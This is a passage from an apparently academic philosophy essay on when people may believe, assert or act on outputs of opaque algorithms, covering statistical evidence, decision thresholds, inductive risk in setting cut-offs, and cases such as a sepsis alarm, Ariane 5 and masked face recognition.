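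According to Lackey, Matilda knows that Derek has cancer, because Nancy is reliable and Matilda has good reason to trust her. But her knowledge is *second-hand*, because it comes only from Nancy's word, and *isolated*, because she knows almost nothing else relevant to the diagnosis. An oncologist who gives her patient a diagnosis should be able to explain or justify at least part of it. Matilda can't, so she is in no position to assert it. Telling a patient something is an act, so if Lackey is right, knowledge is not enough to justify at least one act.

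An opaque algorithm could put Matilda in this position every working day. Suppose Nancy is a program that reads scans, and 99% of its cancer diagnoses are correct. Matilda could tell Derek about the program's record but nothing about his own scan.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with Matilda's statement, or whether anything is. Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, denies that she both knows the diagnosis and is not permitted to assert it. Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, think such cases call for a kind of understanding, not knowledge. If they are right, raising the program's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would not help Matilda, because she would have stronger support for the diagnosis but understand it no better.

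Bird and Hills (2024) give the most damaging reply in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*. They think Matilda does nothing wrong. They describe Sarah, a haematologist whose laboratory analyses blood samples, increasingly with an automated system. The laboratory sends her only the result unless the data are hard to interpret, in which case it sends the data too. One day it reports a straightforward case of anaemia, and Sarah tells the patient that he is anaemic. She is an expert whose knowledge of the case is second-hand and isolated, but it would be absurd to object. Checking the data would have taken up her time and led her to the same conclusion.

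Bird and Hills add that science could not work otherwise. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, briefed the public on infections, variants and vaccines using analysis done almost entirely by his colleagues. He received plenty of criticism, but none for relying on them.

Bird and Hills also suggest two reasons why some readers feel that Matilda has let Derek down. The first is that a patient who pays a specialist's high fees expects the specialist to do the work. Bird and Hills speculate that they don't share the feeling because they use a national health service. The second is that Derek has reason to trust Matilda's reading of a scan, but her training as an oncologist doesn't show that she is a good judge of whom to believe or which software to rely on.

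Opaque algorithms such as the scan-reading program differ from Sarah's laboratory in one respect, which is that nobody could go through their reasoning, however much time they had. Sarah could review the data behind any of the laboratory's results, and the laboratory passes the doubtful ones to her.

Whether that matters to Derek depends on what he needs from the conversation. In another of Bird and Hills's cases, Samira, a haematologist, sees her partner's name on a list of results and decides to break the news herself. She wouldn't have done so for a disease outside her specialism, because the person who gives a diagnosis should be able to answer questions about prognosis and treatment. Matilda could answer many such questions even if a program made the diagnosis. She would have to look at the scan before Derek arrives to find out how large the tumour is and whether it has spread. To answer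 his questions, she needs to know about his cancer, which is much easier than understanding the program.

Bird and Hills limit their defence to science and medicine. In ethics, they say, it might be important for people to reach their own judgement from their own grasp of what matters. A physician can take a blood count on trust, but if a program told her that it would be wrong to keep treating Derek, she could hardly repeat this to his family without reasons of her own.

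### Evidence about a group

When the act is blaming or punishing someone, a very high probability of guilt may not justify even the belief that he is guilty. Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only 10 bought tickets. John was there, and nobody knows anything else about him. The chance that he got in without paying is 99%, but most people think a court should not convict him on this basis. They would accept a video of him climbing the fence, even if videos of that quality were wrong 1% of the time.

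Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that statistical evidence of this kind lacks the right causal connection to the fact it supports. If John climbed the fence, his climbing caused the video but did next to nothing to produce the figure of 99%. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) rejects the causal theory of knowledge behind her account and asks instead what people would have believed if John had been innocent. It calls a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (The sensitivity of a medical test is a different concept, the share of cases it detects.) If John had bought a ticket, there would probably be no video to convince the court of his guilt, but the percentage would have been the same.

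The same contrast arises outside court. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. If she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, she does know, even if the chance of a misprint makes her just as likely to be wrong.

Enoch and colleagues then raise the best objection to their own account: why should the law care about sensitivity if ignoring good statistics leads to more mistakes? They ask readers to choose between two criminal court systems for their children to live under. One convicts only on evidence that provides knowledge, while the other doesn't require this but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

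They answer that statistical convictions would ruin the incentive to obey the law. If courts convict on the percentage, John can expect a conviction whether or not he buys a ticket, so he may as well keep his money. A court that relies on videos gives him a reason to pay. They concede that some cases lack this incentive problem or have stronger considerations on the other side. In those cases, their account gives the law no reason to be more suspicious of statistics than of other evidence.

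In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak looks at blame between individuals, where incentives matter less. A woman leaves her phone in a seminar room and comes back to find it gone. Only Jake and Barbara were there, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, so the chance that Jake took it is 10 in 11, or about 91%. If the woman had to bet, she should bet on Jake. But Buchak thinks the woman should not believe he took it or blame him. If men and women were equally likely to steal phones, and a witness who is right 90% of the time said Jake took it, she could believe it and blame him, even though the probability would be slightly lower.

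Buchak argues that people should blame someone only if they believe he did wrong, and that statistics like these justify high confidence but not that belief. An opponent might say that blaming an innocent person is simply a bad outcome, so people need only a high probability of guilt before they risk it. Buchak replies that some probability would then be high enough, but nobody may blame a person for theft merely because 99.9% of people like him steal. The opponent would also have to explain why a 90% probability based on a witness is enough when a 91% probability based on statistics is not.

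If she is right, the problem arises before anyone acts. The statistics justify believing that Jake *probably* took the phone, but blaming him requires believing that he took it. The physician faced a similar gap between "a 27% chance of infection" and "infected", though a better alarm could close hers.

No theory yet explains all of these verdicts. In *Statistical resentment*, Enoch and Spectre consider an office where 95% of the staff badmouth one another. That figure doesn't make it appropriate to resent a particular colleague, though a reliable friend's report about her could. They admit they have found no fully general explanation. They think part of the difficulty is that resentment is more than a belief, so it is subject to practical norms as well as epistemic ones.

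Some algorithmic outputs are like the video and others are like the percentage. The way to tell is to ask whether the output would probably have been different if the fact about this person had been different:

| Output | Had the fact been different | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| A DNA match with a sample from the crime scene | An innocent man's DNA would probably not match | The video |
| A tax-fraud flag that responds to a gap between declared income and bank deposits | An honest taxpayer would probably have no gap | The video |
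| A tax-fraud flag that responds to the taxpayer's district and trade | An honest taxpayer there would get the same flag | The percentage |
| The label "criminal", from the distance between someone's eyes | A law-abiding man would have the same eyes | The percentage |
| A prisoner's risk score, from his age and record | He would have the same score if he were never going to reoffend | The percentage |

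Enoch and colleagues treat DNA evidence in this way, although its strength is statistical. The entry for risk scores fits Smart and colleagues' complaint that a model may accurately predict how many of 10,000 similar prisoners police will arrest again, but cannot be used to explain why this prisoner would be one of them.

You can't tell from a test record alone which sort of output an algorithm produces. An alarm that only weighed babies and went off for the lightest tenth would stay silent for most healthy babies, which would look good in a test. But it would go off for a very small baby whether or not she was infected. So before anyone uses an algorithm to blame or punish people, someone needs to find out which features its outputs depend on. Investigators can often do this by changing the inputs one at a time, without following every step of the computation.

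The weighing alarm would be an acceptable reason to watch small babies more closely. Treating a baby doesn't accuse her of anything, and statistics are often enough to justify precautions. For example, people can avoid a deli with a poor record without first establishing that today's sandwich is bad.

Prison is harder to classify as a precaution or a punishment. A judge may regard extra months for a high risk score as a precaution, but the prisoner loses the same months he would lose as a punishment. A milder case is Buchak's example of a shopkeeper who watches a teenager because teenagers often shoplift. Watching her may be in his interest, but it also comes close to calling her a thief.

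### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

According to all of these arguments, a good record is not enough, but in medicine, patients can die while doctors wait for more. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Withholding either drug until someone could explain it would have been cruel. Aristotle observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with only theory.

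Explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying at higher rates than those who were not.

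A physician's own judgement is also hard to follow. When she decides that a frail patient should not have a drug tested on healthier people, she relies on associations she could not list, and an equally good colleague might decide differently. Researchers can at least run an algorithm on ten thousand old cases and count its mistakes.

Suppose the hospital could replace the sepsis alarm with a scoring sheet that everyone on the ward understands. The sheet gives no more false alarms, but catches 80% of infections instead of 90%. If 200 of 10,000 babies have an infection, the alarm misses 20 of them and the sheet misses 40. Choosing the sheet because staff can follow it would leave 20 more infections undetected, and the parents could fairly question whether the staff's understanding justified that. Some writers call the general preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice".

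*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers this charge by pointing out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to take this into account. The reply has some force because an alarm helps only if people respond to it. If physicians acted on all of the sheet's correct warnings but only three quarters of the opaque alarm's, the alarm would lead to treatment for 135 infected babies and the sheet to treatment for 160. But the hospital might do better to train its physicians to use the alarm than to give them a worse tool that they like.

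The accuracy argument is very strong against Rudin's proposal to keep black boxes out of medicine. It is also strong against anyone who concludes from Matilda's case that physicians should never rely on an output they can't explain. It is much weaker against Durán and Jongsma, who accept opaque algorithms and want people to deliberate about the results. Smart and colleagues also ask for procedures around the model rather than a less accurate one.

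The comparison with drugs also sets a demanding standard. Lithium is a good treatment because patients who take it do better. The alarm's record shows only how often it agrees with blood cultures, and an accurate alarm could still fail to improve the babies' treatment. The equivalent evidence would be a trial in which babies did better on wards with the alarm than on wards without it. With that evidence, a hospital would have about as good a reason to use the alarm as to prescribe lithium.

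The comparison is weaker outside medicine. A patient takes lithium for her own benefit, and she can usually refuse it. A prisoner with a high risk score may be kept in prison to make other people safer. He is harmed if the score is wrong, and he cannot refuse to be scored. Even if a trial showed that releasing prisoners according to their scores reduces crime, it could not show that a particular prisoner deserved another year in prison.

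### A thermometer, a scanner and an adviser

Much of the gap between believing and acting has nothing to do with algorithms. A nurse who reads 39°C on a thermometer is justified in believing that the baby has a fever, even if she doesn't know how the sensor works. The reading doesn't settle whether to give antibiotics, so the argument from the two physicians applies to thermometers too. Yet nobody thinks her unfit to report the temperature or wants an appeals procedure for it. She can check the reading with another thermometer in a minute, and many people could explain how the instrument works. The reading would also have been different if the baby's temperature had been.

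An MRI scanner is a closer comparison. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians use these scanners without fully understanding them, but control and understand them well enough to answer for mistakes. However, a scanner only produces an image, and a radiologist decides what it shows. If the patient moved and blurred part of the image, she can disregard the blur. A program that reads the scan delivers a diagnosis, so a physician who sees only the diagnosis may never notice the blur. Engineers can also explain how the scanner turns signals into an image, while nobody can explain in the same way how the program turns the image into a diagnosis of cancer.

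A human adviser can be more opaque than either machine. Matilda can't observe Nancy's reasoning, but she could ring Nancy and ask whether the mass might be an inflammation. Nancy might give a reason, go back to the scan or change her mind. Her explanation of the diagnosis may be partly invented afterwards, as people's explanations of their decisions often are, but the question still helps if it makes her look again.

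The sepsis alarm can only keep sounding. A program that answers questions in words would be more like Nancy, provided that new information could change its diagnosis and that its answers were related to how it reached that diagnosis. Until the ward has such a program, the physician can ask a colleague to examine the baby and tell her what he sees.

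## How much reliability an action requires

Suppose the colleague examines the baby and finds nothing that settles the matter, so the chance of infection is still about 27%. The physician has to decide whether that is high enough to start antibiotics. Let C be the harm of treating a baby who has no infection, and M the harm of not treating a baby who has one.

### A threshold for acting

If the probability of infection is p, the expected harm of treating is (1 − p) × C, because treatment is a mistake only if the baby is healthy. The expected harm of waiting is p × M. Treating is the better choice when waiting has the higher expected harm:

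p × M > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + M) > C, and dividing by C + M gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + M)

Suppose a missed infection is 20 times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the physician should treat. If each needless course counts as one unit of harm, treating after all 67 warnings does 49 units of harm, while treating after none does 360. She still wouldn't be justified in believing that any particular one of these babies is infected.

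A report can also be reliable enough to believe but not reliable enough to act on. Suppose another program on the ward reads scans, and 95% of its reports that part of a baby's bowel has died are correct. A reliabilist would let a surgeon believe such a report. But suppose that removing healthy bowel is 99 times as bad as waiting an hour for a second scan when the bowel has died. The threshold for operating is then 99%, so 95% is too low. If each such wait does 1 unit of harm, operating after 100 reports would mean 5 needless operations and 495 units of harm, while waiting each time would do 95 units.

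No single level of reliability is enough for every action. If a missed infection is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the sepsis alarm could be much less reliable and still be worth acting on. If it fired for 350 of the 980 healthy babies instead of 49, only about 65% of its outputs would be correct. But almost 5% of its warnings would be true, so treating after a warning would still be slightly better than waiting.

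The alarm could also fail the test on a ward where infections are rarer, even with the same error rates. Suppose only 20 of 10,000 babies there have an infection. The alarm catches 18 of them and fires for 499 of the 9,980 healthy ones, so about 3.5% of its warnings are true. That is below the threshold, so physicians there should not treat on a warning alone.

The formula works only if someone can measure both harms on the same scale, and it doesn't apply to accusations. The woman in Buchak's example may lock up her next phone because Jake probably took the last one, but no ratio of harms gives her grounds to blame him.

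### Acting on a chance

If a physician needs a justified belief before she acts, as Durán and Jongsma hold, that belief only has to be about the baby's chance of infection.

In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley defend a stricter rule, that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she *knows* it. An obvious objection is that people can act sensibly without such knowledge. For example, a driver at a fork in the road thinks a restaurant is somewhat more likely to be on the left and can't check, so he sensibly turns left without knowing where it is. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that he does know that the restaurant is more likely to be on the left, and he can act on that. He could also act on the facts that make it likely, such as that three of the five people he asked pointed left. Similarly, the physician can act on the fact that 18 of every 67 warnings are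 true.

Believing that something is likely and believing that it is true can lead to different actions. In another of Hawthorne and Stanley's examples, a person who thinks rain is likely takes an umbrella on his walk, but he would have cancelled the walk if he had believed it would rain. A physician who believes there is a 27% chance that the baby is infected starts antibiotics and keeps looking for other explanations. A physician who believes the baby is infected is also right to start antibiotics, but she does so for a bad reason and may stop looking for other explanations.

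In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) denies that a person needs knowledge to act on a belief. A woman looks up a train online and leaves her office at noon to catch the 12:20 express. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Her belief is justified and true, but she is right by luck and so doesn't know. Brown thinks it is still appropriate for her to rely on her belief, and her partner would have no complaint if he found out about the hacker.

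Hawthorne and Stanley would answer that she has broken the rule but has a good excuse. They also describe a case where a justified belief doesn't seem to be even an excuse. Hannah's husband Mordechai goes missing in a war, and after five years she reasonably concludes that he is dead and remarries. When he comes home, he may fairly complain that she remarried without knowing whether he was dead. But Hannah, unlike the traveller, was wrong, so Mordechai's complaint may have more to do with what he has lost than with a rule about knowledge. For the physician, a justified belief about the chance seems to be enough.

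### Do higher stakes make it harder to know?

The surgeon with the bowel scan seemed justified in her belief, even though she shouldn't act on it. Some philosophers deny that this is possible. They think evidence that would otherwise justify a belief no longer does when a mistake would be serious enough. This view is called *pragmatic encroachment*.

The usual illustration is a pair of bank cases that Keith DeRose and Jason Stanley made famous. A man wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday, but the queues are long. He remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays, so he plans to come back then. In one version, missing the deposit would cost him a small fine. In the other, it would be disastrous. His memory is equally good in both versions, and the bank will be open, but many people would say he knows this only in the first.

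Fantl and McGrath (2002), in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, describe a similar pair of cases about a stranger's remark that a train stops in Foxboro. They think intuitions about these cases are correct but too weak to settle the matter, so they argue from the principle that if someone knows something, it should be fine for her to act as if it were true.

Suppose the surgeon knows that part of the bowel has died, and also knows that if it has, operating now is best. She can infer that operating now is best, so it must be rational for her to operate now. But it isn't rational, because she should wait for the second scan. So she doesn't know that part of the bowel has died.

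Fantl and McGrath extend the argument from knowledge to justification. Two people with the same evidence and aims should prefer the same actions, even if only one of them has knowledge. They conclude that a person is justified in believing something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true.

This conclusion removes the gap between belief and action in the surgeon's case, but it also means that a student who reads the same report and has nothing to decide might be justified in believing it when the surgeon is not. Fantl and McGrath also accept a much stranger result. Suppose someone would suffer an infinite loss if she acted on the belief that she has hands and was wrong. They say that if she were even slightly less than certain, she would not be justified in believing that she has hands.

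Baumann argues in *Knowledge across Contexts* that such views run into serious problems when people in different situations make claims about each other's knowledge. Suppose the surgeon grants that the student knows the bowel has died. Nobody can know something false, so she could infer that it has died and go ahead, even though she has learned nothing new about the baby. A defender of pragmatic encroachment has to explain why she can't do this.

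Purists hold that practical matters such as the stakes affect what a person should do, but not how well justified her beliefs are. Fantl and McGrath discuss a version by Richard Foley, who distinguishes epistemically rational belief from responsible belief. Only responsible belief requires more evidence when the issue is more important. On this view, the surgeon is as justified as the student in believing the report, but she would be irresponsible to stop investigating.

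The threshold formula gives purists some help. Hawthorne and Stanley describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize, in which someone offers a ticket holder one cent for her ticket. It would be absurd for her to sell on the grounds that she will lose. Hawthorne and Stanley say this is because she doesn't know she will lose. The formula explains why she should keep the ticket without settling whether she knows this. Selling a winning ticket would cost her $4,999.99, and keeping a losing one would cost her a cent, so she should sell only if her chance of losing is above 99.9998%. Her actual chance of losing is 99.99%.

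That suggests we can explain many of the cases without pragmatic encroachment, though it doesn't refute the view, because its defenders agree about what she should do.

### The surgeon who checks

Brown's example of a surgeon challenges the idea that knowing something is enough to act on it. The surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney that afternoon. Once the patient is under anaesthetic, the surgeon stops to read the notes. A puzzled student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney it is. The nurse says that of course she knows, but she shouldn't operate before checking, because removing the wrong one would be terrible.

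If the nurse is right, the surgeon knows that the left kidney is diseased but shouldn't yet act on it. A defender of pragmatic encroachment could say that she stopped knowing when the stakes rose. Brown points out that this can't explain bets with small stakes and terrible odds. Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to accept a bet that pays a tiny fraction of a penny if she was and costs her £3 if she wasn't. A possible loss of £3 is too small for high stakes to explain why she shouldn't bet. Hawthorne and Stanley admit this, and say that a defender who relies on stakes alone must hold that people like Liz ought to take the bet, which is hard to believe.

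Brown concludes that the standard for acting varies with the situation and may be lower or higher than knowledge. The surgeon's check shows why, since it is worth making if the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the burden of checking. Suppose her memory fails once in 10,000 operations and each check takes a minute. She and her colleagues would spend about 167 hours checking to save one patient from losing a healthy kidney, which most hospitals would consider worthwhile.

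The physician may also be able to test before she treats. Suppose a blood test could establish for certain whether a baby is infected and does a tenth as much harm as needless antibiotics. Testing all 67 babies does 6.7 units of harm. If waiting for the result does one unit of harm to each of the 18 infected babies, the total is 24.7, about half the 49 units from treating everyone at once. If waiting does three units of harm to each of them, the total is 60.7, and she should treat first. So a warning can be reliable enough to justify a test but not treatment, though the delay may be too dangerous to make testing worthwhile.

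The surgeon's notes are a useful check because they don't depend on her memory that afternoon. The physician needs evidence that could contradict the alarm, because running the alarm again on the same readings would usually give the same output.

### Moral stakes and the bar for reliability

Schmidt and Blatt apply pragmatic encroachment to algorithms. They argue that the higher the moral stakes, the larger the share of true beliefs a system must produce to count as reliable. For their rescue robot, that share must be very high, because a false belief about radiation could put the public and the emergency services in extreme danger. They also expect anyone who vouches for a high-stakes system to give more elaborate reasons.

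This would stop a manufacturer from calling a system reliable for every purpose because it is right 95% of the time. But higher stakes don't always require a higher probability before acting. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so if both double, it stays the same. If only the infection becomes more dangerous, so that missing it is 99 times as bad as needless treatment, the threshold for treating falls from 4.8% to 1%. To withhold treatment, the physician would then have to be 99% sure that the baby is healthy, up from about 95%. Christopher Hookway, whom Fantl and McGrath quote, similarly observes that people are more willing to act on limited evidence when inaction is riskier.

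Schmidt and Blatt partly allow for this by asking assessors to consider false positives and false negatives separately, and to look at error rates for different social groups. But it is unclear what a hospital with those figures gains by also asking whether the alarm is "reliable" given the stakes. A purist could accept all of their practical advice by asking instead whether the alarm is reliable *enough to act on*. That wording also suits certifiers better, since they can measure how often a system makes each kind of error without knowing everything its users will do with the outputs.

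### Who has already weighed the harms?

So far the physician has done the weighing, but the alarm's developer did some of it before she ever heard a warning. Suppose the alarm calculates a score for each baby and fires if the score is above a cut-off. The developer tried three cut-offs on the same 1,000 babies and chose the middle one:

| Cut-off | Infections caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 980) | Correct outputs | Best of the three if missing an infection is |
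|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 14 | 10 | 98.4% | less than about 10 times as bad as needless treatment |
| Middle | 18 | 49 | 94.9% | about 10 to 98 times as bad |
| Low | 19 | 147 | 85.2% | more than 98 times as bad |

Moving from the high cut-off to the middle one catches 4 more infections and adds 39 false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing an infection is more than about 10 times as bad as treating a healthy baby. Moving from the middle cut-off to the low one catches 1 more infection and adds 98 false alarms. So if physicians treat after every warning, the middle cut-off makes sense only if missing an infection is between about 10 and 98 times as bad as treating a healthy baby. The developer has taken a position on this, perhaps without noticing. A developer who wanted the most correct outputs would choose the high cut-off, which amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

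Philosophers of science call the underlying problem *inductive risk*. Anyone who accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence may be wrong, and how much evidence to demand depends partly on which error would be worse. Richard Rudner made this argument in 1953. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended it to earlier stages of research, such as choosing a method and interpreting the data.

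In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) draws on this work to argue that algorithms for predicting reoffending are value-laden, much as human decisions are. Designing them requires trade-offs that reflect people's values and can affect some groups much more than others. For example, someone has to decide which scores count as "high risk". A lower cut-off gives that label to more of the people who will reoffend, but also to more of those who won't.

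The developer could leave more of the weighing to the physician by showing her each baby's probability of infection instead of a warning. At the low cut-off, 19 of 166 warnings are correct, or about 11%. If missing an infection is 20 times as bad as needless treatment, treating every baby with a warning seems justified. But only one of the 99 babies flagged solely because of the lower cut-off has an infection, a chance of about 1%, which is too low to justify treatment. A physician who gets the same warning for all 166 babies can't tell which of them belong to this low-risk group.

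Even if the algorithm showed probabilities, its developer would still have to judge which babies in the old records count as infected, and how much testing is enough before the hospital relies on the figures.

Developers have to make some of these choices, and they know better than anyone how many false alarms each cut-off produces, but that doesn't make them authorities on how bad a false alarm is. In the hospital, both kinds of harm fall mainly on the babies, and their parents can speak for them. The hospital could therefore choose a cut-off with physicians and parents, and let physicians depart from it when a family's situation calls for that. But a physician can only reconsider the warnings she receives. The original choice of cut-off matters most for babies who score just below it, because no alarm sounds and she may never learn how close they were.

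In sentencing, a false "high risk" label harms a prisoner who poses no danger, while a missed danger harms a future victim. Neither of them can fairly settle the trade-off alone, so a legislature or court that has to answer to both should settle it. Biddle examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, an influential decision about using proprietary reoffending scores in sentencing. If a company keeps its score's cut-off and the reasons for it secret, a judge can't correct for the trade-off the company made, even if the score only informs her decision and she is free to disagree with it.

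Besides an accuracy figure, users therefore need the false-positive and false-negative rates at the chosen cut-off and at nearby ones, the share of people in the test who had the condition, what the developer counted as having it, and who chose the cut-off and why. The "construction model" that Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give certifiers would be a natural place to record this, provided that users can see it too. With this information, the physicians on the ward with only 20 infections in 10,000 babies could see that the developer had chosen the cut-off for a ward where infection is ten times as common.

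## Failures that cannot be foreseen

Even a well-chosen cut-off leaves some mistakes. If hospitals use the sepsis alarm on 100,000 babies, about 2,000 will have an infection, and the alarm will miss about 200 of those. It will also give about 4,900 false warnings for the 98,000 healthy babies. The hospitals can estimate these totals before they switch the alarm on, but not which babies it will get wrong.

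People can act responsibly on an algorithm without knowing which cases it will get wrong. If a physician knew that an alarm was about to miss a particular baby, she would treat the baby anyway and the miss would do no harm. Requiring such knowledge would also rule out blood tests, drugs and the physician's own judgement, which all fail some patients whom nobody can identify beforehand. It is more reasonable to expect a hospital to know roughly how many errors will occur and to prepare for them, for example by having nurses keep examining babies for whom the alarm is silent.

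But the forecast of 200 misses depends on the alarm working as well in use as it did in tests. If the misses are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 160 and 240. If a bad batch of sensors makes the alarm miss every infection in a fifth of the hospitals, the total will be about 560. So a hospital also needs some idea of the circumstances in which the alarm would fail more often than usual.

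### Program, method and environment

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Durán quotes, complains that when deep learning goes wrong, its users can't tell whether the fault is in the program, the method or a changed environment. Durán derives three classes of error from this remark. Program errors are miscalculations, such as rounding a number wrongly. Method errors come from using a technique that doesn't suit the task, such as telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A change in the environment can make an algorithm's outputs unsuitable even if it worked well before.

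Durán's example of a program error is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the unit that measured the rocket's movements failed to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a format too small to hold it. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any error. The main computer read the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

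The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error of this kind and had protected four of them. They left the one that caused the failure unprotected because they wrongly believed it had a large safety margin. The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5, but they had kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

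The accident fits all three classes. A number overflowed, the shutdown rule suited random hardware faults but not design errors, and the software was running on a rocket it wasn't written for. Pearl's classes are therefore more useful for investigating a failure than for predicting one. This failure could have been foreseen. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one, because the project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification.

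Face recognition during the COVID-19 pandemic is a clearer case of a changed environment. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested 89 algorithms that developers submitted before the pandemic. They added digital masks to photographs of travellers at border crossings and had each algorithm compare them with unmasked photographs from immigration applications. The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people without masks and about 5% of people with the largest masks. Some other algorithms that failed on fewer than 1% of bare faces failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones.

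It was predictable that masks would cause problems, but results on unmasked faces did not show which algorithms would still work well. Developers could work on the problem once they knew about it, and in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (2020), the same researchers found evidence that a number of them had adapted their algorithms to masks.

### One grave error

Suppose a forensic program has correctly identified 9,999 suspects and then picks out an innocent man. Its success rate falls from 100% to 99.99%, so someone who measures reliability by how often the program is right has almost no reason to consider it less reliable. In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that a single error like this can still be serious enough that the program no longer counts as a source of knowledge. He called such failures "statistically insignificant but serious errors", or SIS-errors.

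Durán takes the challenge seriously because forensic experts increasingly use algorithms as evidence in their own right. An expert who also has the suspect's DNA can catch a mistaken match, but without DNA the algorithm's mistake may decide the case.

Humphreys does not say how to tell a serious error from an ordinary one. Durán leaves this to the relevant community and adds that a serious error need not be morally serious. But the forensic program has made much the same mistake as a phone that labels a photograph with the wrong cousin's name. Its error seems serious because an innocent man may go to prison. That is a reason to demand a higher probability before *acting* on a match, but it doesn't show that the program is less likely to be right about the next suspect.

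Other errors are serious because they cast doubt on how an algorithm works. Suppose the sepsis alarm fails to go off for a baby with a high fever and collapsing blood pressure. Missing this baby lowers the alarm's success rate no more than missing one with hardly any symptoms, but it suggests that the alarm doesn't respond to fever or blood pressure at all. A patient would similarly lose confidence in a physician who thought the heart was in the abdomen, however good her record. Humphreys is right about these errors, but a reliabilist can agree with him. If reliability is a propensity, as Durán holds, one bizarre mistake can be strong evidence of how the algorithm would perform on new cases.

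Whether an error is statistically insignificant also depends on which cases one counts. Durán calls the failure of Ariane's measuring unit statistically insignificant because it happened once in the unit's whole history of flights and tests. But it happened on the unit's only flight on Ariane 5's trajectory, and the unit failed again when investigators simulated that flight, so the relevant failure rate for the people launching an Ariane 5 was close to 100%.

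### Durán's defence

Durán traces each grave error to a fault in the reliability indicators, the tests and practices that gave people reason to trust the algorithm. An indicator is *inadequate* if it supports reliability only in some circumstances, as good results on bare faces do. It is *incorrect* if it is the wrong kind of evidence, and he puts the accuracy score for the classifier of "criminal" faces in this group. An indicator can also be *missing*, as when NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because nobody had checked how it treated prescriptions for her pets.

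Durán then separates random errors from systematic ones. A student who understands the mathematics may still give a wrong answer once, and a sound program may produce one absurd output because of a passing fault. He calls this "epistemic bad luck" and thinks it is no reason to stop trusting the program. He proposes checking whether an error was bad luck by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If a passing fault spoils one run in a million, the chance of two in a row is one in a trillion, so an error that recurs is almost certainly systematic.

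This test excuses very few of the errors that matter. A trained classifier usually gives the same output for the same input, so nearly all its mistakes will recur. Programs that choose their outputs partly at random, as many chatbots do, may not repeat a mistake when given the same input again. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain medical question 2% of the time. A user who sees that answer and asks again has a 98% chance of getting a safe one. The user may well conclude that the first answer was bad luck, although Durán claims only that a recurring error is systematic. If 100,000 people ask the question, about 2,000 will get the dangerous answer.

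A reviewer objected that people can't always rerun an algorithm, citing Ariane 5 as the example. Durán replies that the rocket is better understood as a case of an incorrect indicator. The flight came close to including a rerun, because the rocket carried a second measuring unit with identical hardware and software, which had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds before the first. Durán's test would have identified the error as systematic, but too late to save the rocket.

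For inadequate indicators, he proposes that reliability should be *conditional* on context. Someone who can recognise a barn on a clear day should suspend judgement in fog, but she has no reason to distrust her eyes permanently. Likewise, border guards should stop relying on a face-recognition program when travellers wear masks. They can rely on it again when the masks come off, or sooner if developers replace its method with one that handles covered faces.

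For incorrect indicators, Durán borrows the idea of a *defeater*, something that would remove a person's justification if she took it into account. People may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available that would make them give up their belief in the output. A user of the face classifier, for example, should replace facial measurements with an indicator based on theories of what leads people to commit crimes. The new indicator may cause problems elsewhere, so Durán also requires that nothing else defeat it.

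What the clause requires depends on what "available" means. The engineers could have asked for Ariane 5's trajectory, so it was available in that sense, but nobody working on the unit had it in mind. If only the evidence that people have in mind counts, they can keep their justification by not looking. The clause is much more demanding if it covers everything they could have found, and Durán would then need to explain how hard they have to look.

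A missing indicator is harder to deal with, because people don't know what they have failed to check. Durán relies here on scientific and public debate, which he would allow to override the other indicators. He recognises that checking every output would defeat the purpose of the algorithm, so he wants people to scrutinise critical ones, such as a flag for drug misuse. On the ward, physicians would then check the 67 warnings in every 1,000 outputs, but the missed infections are among the 933 outputs that gave no warning.

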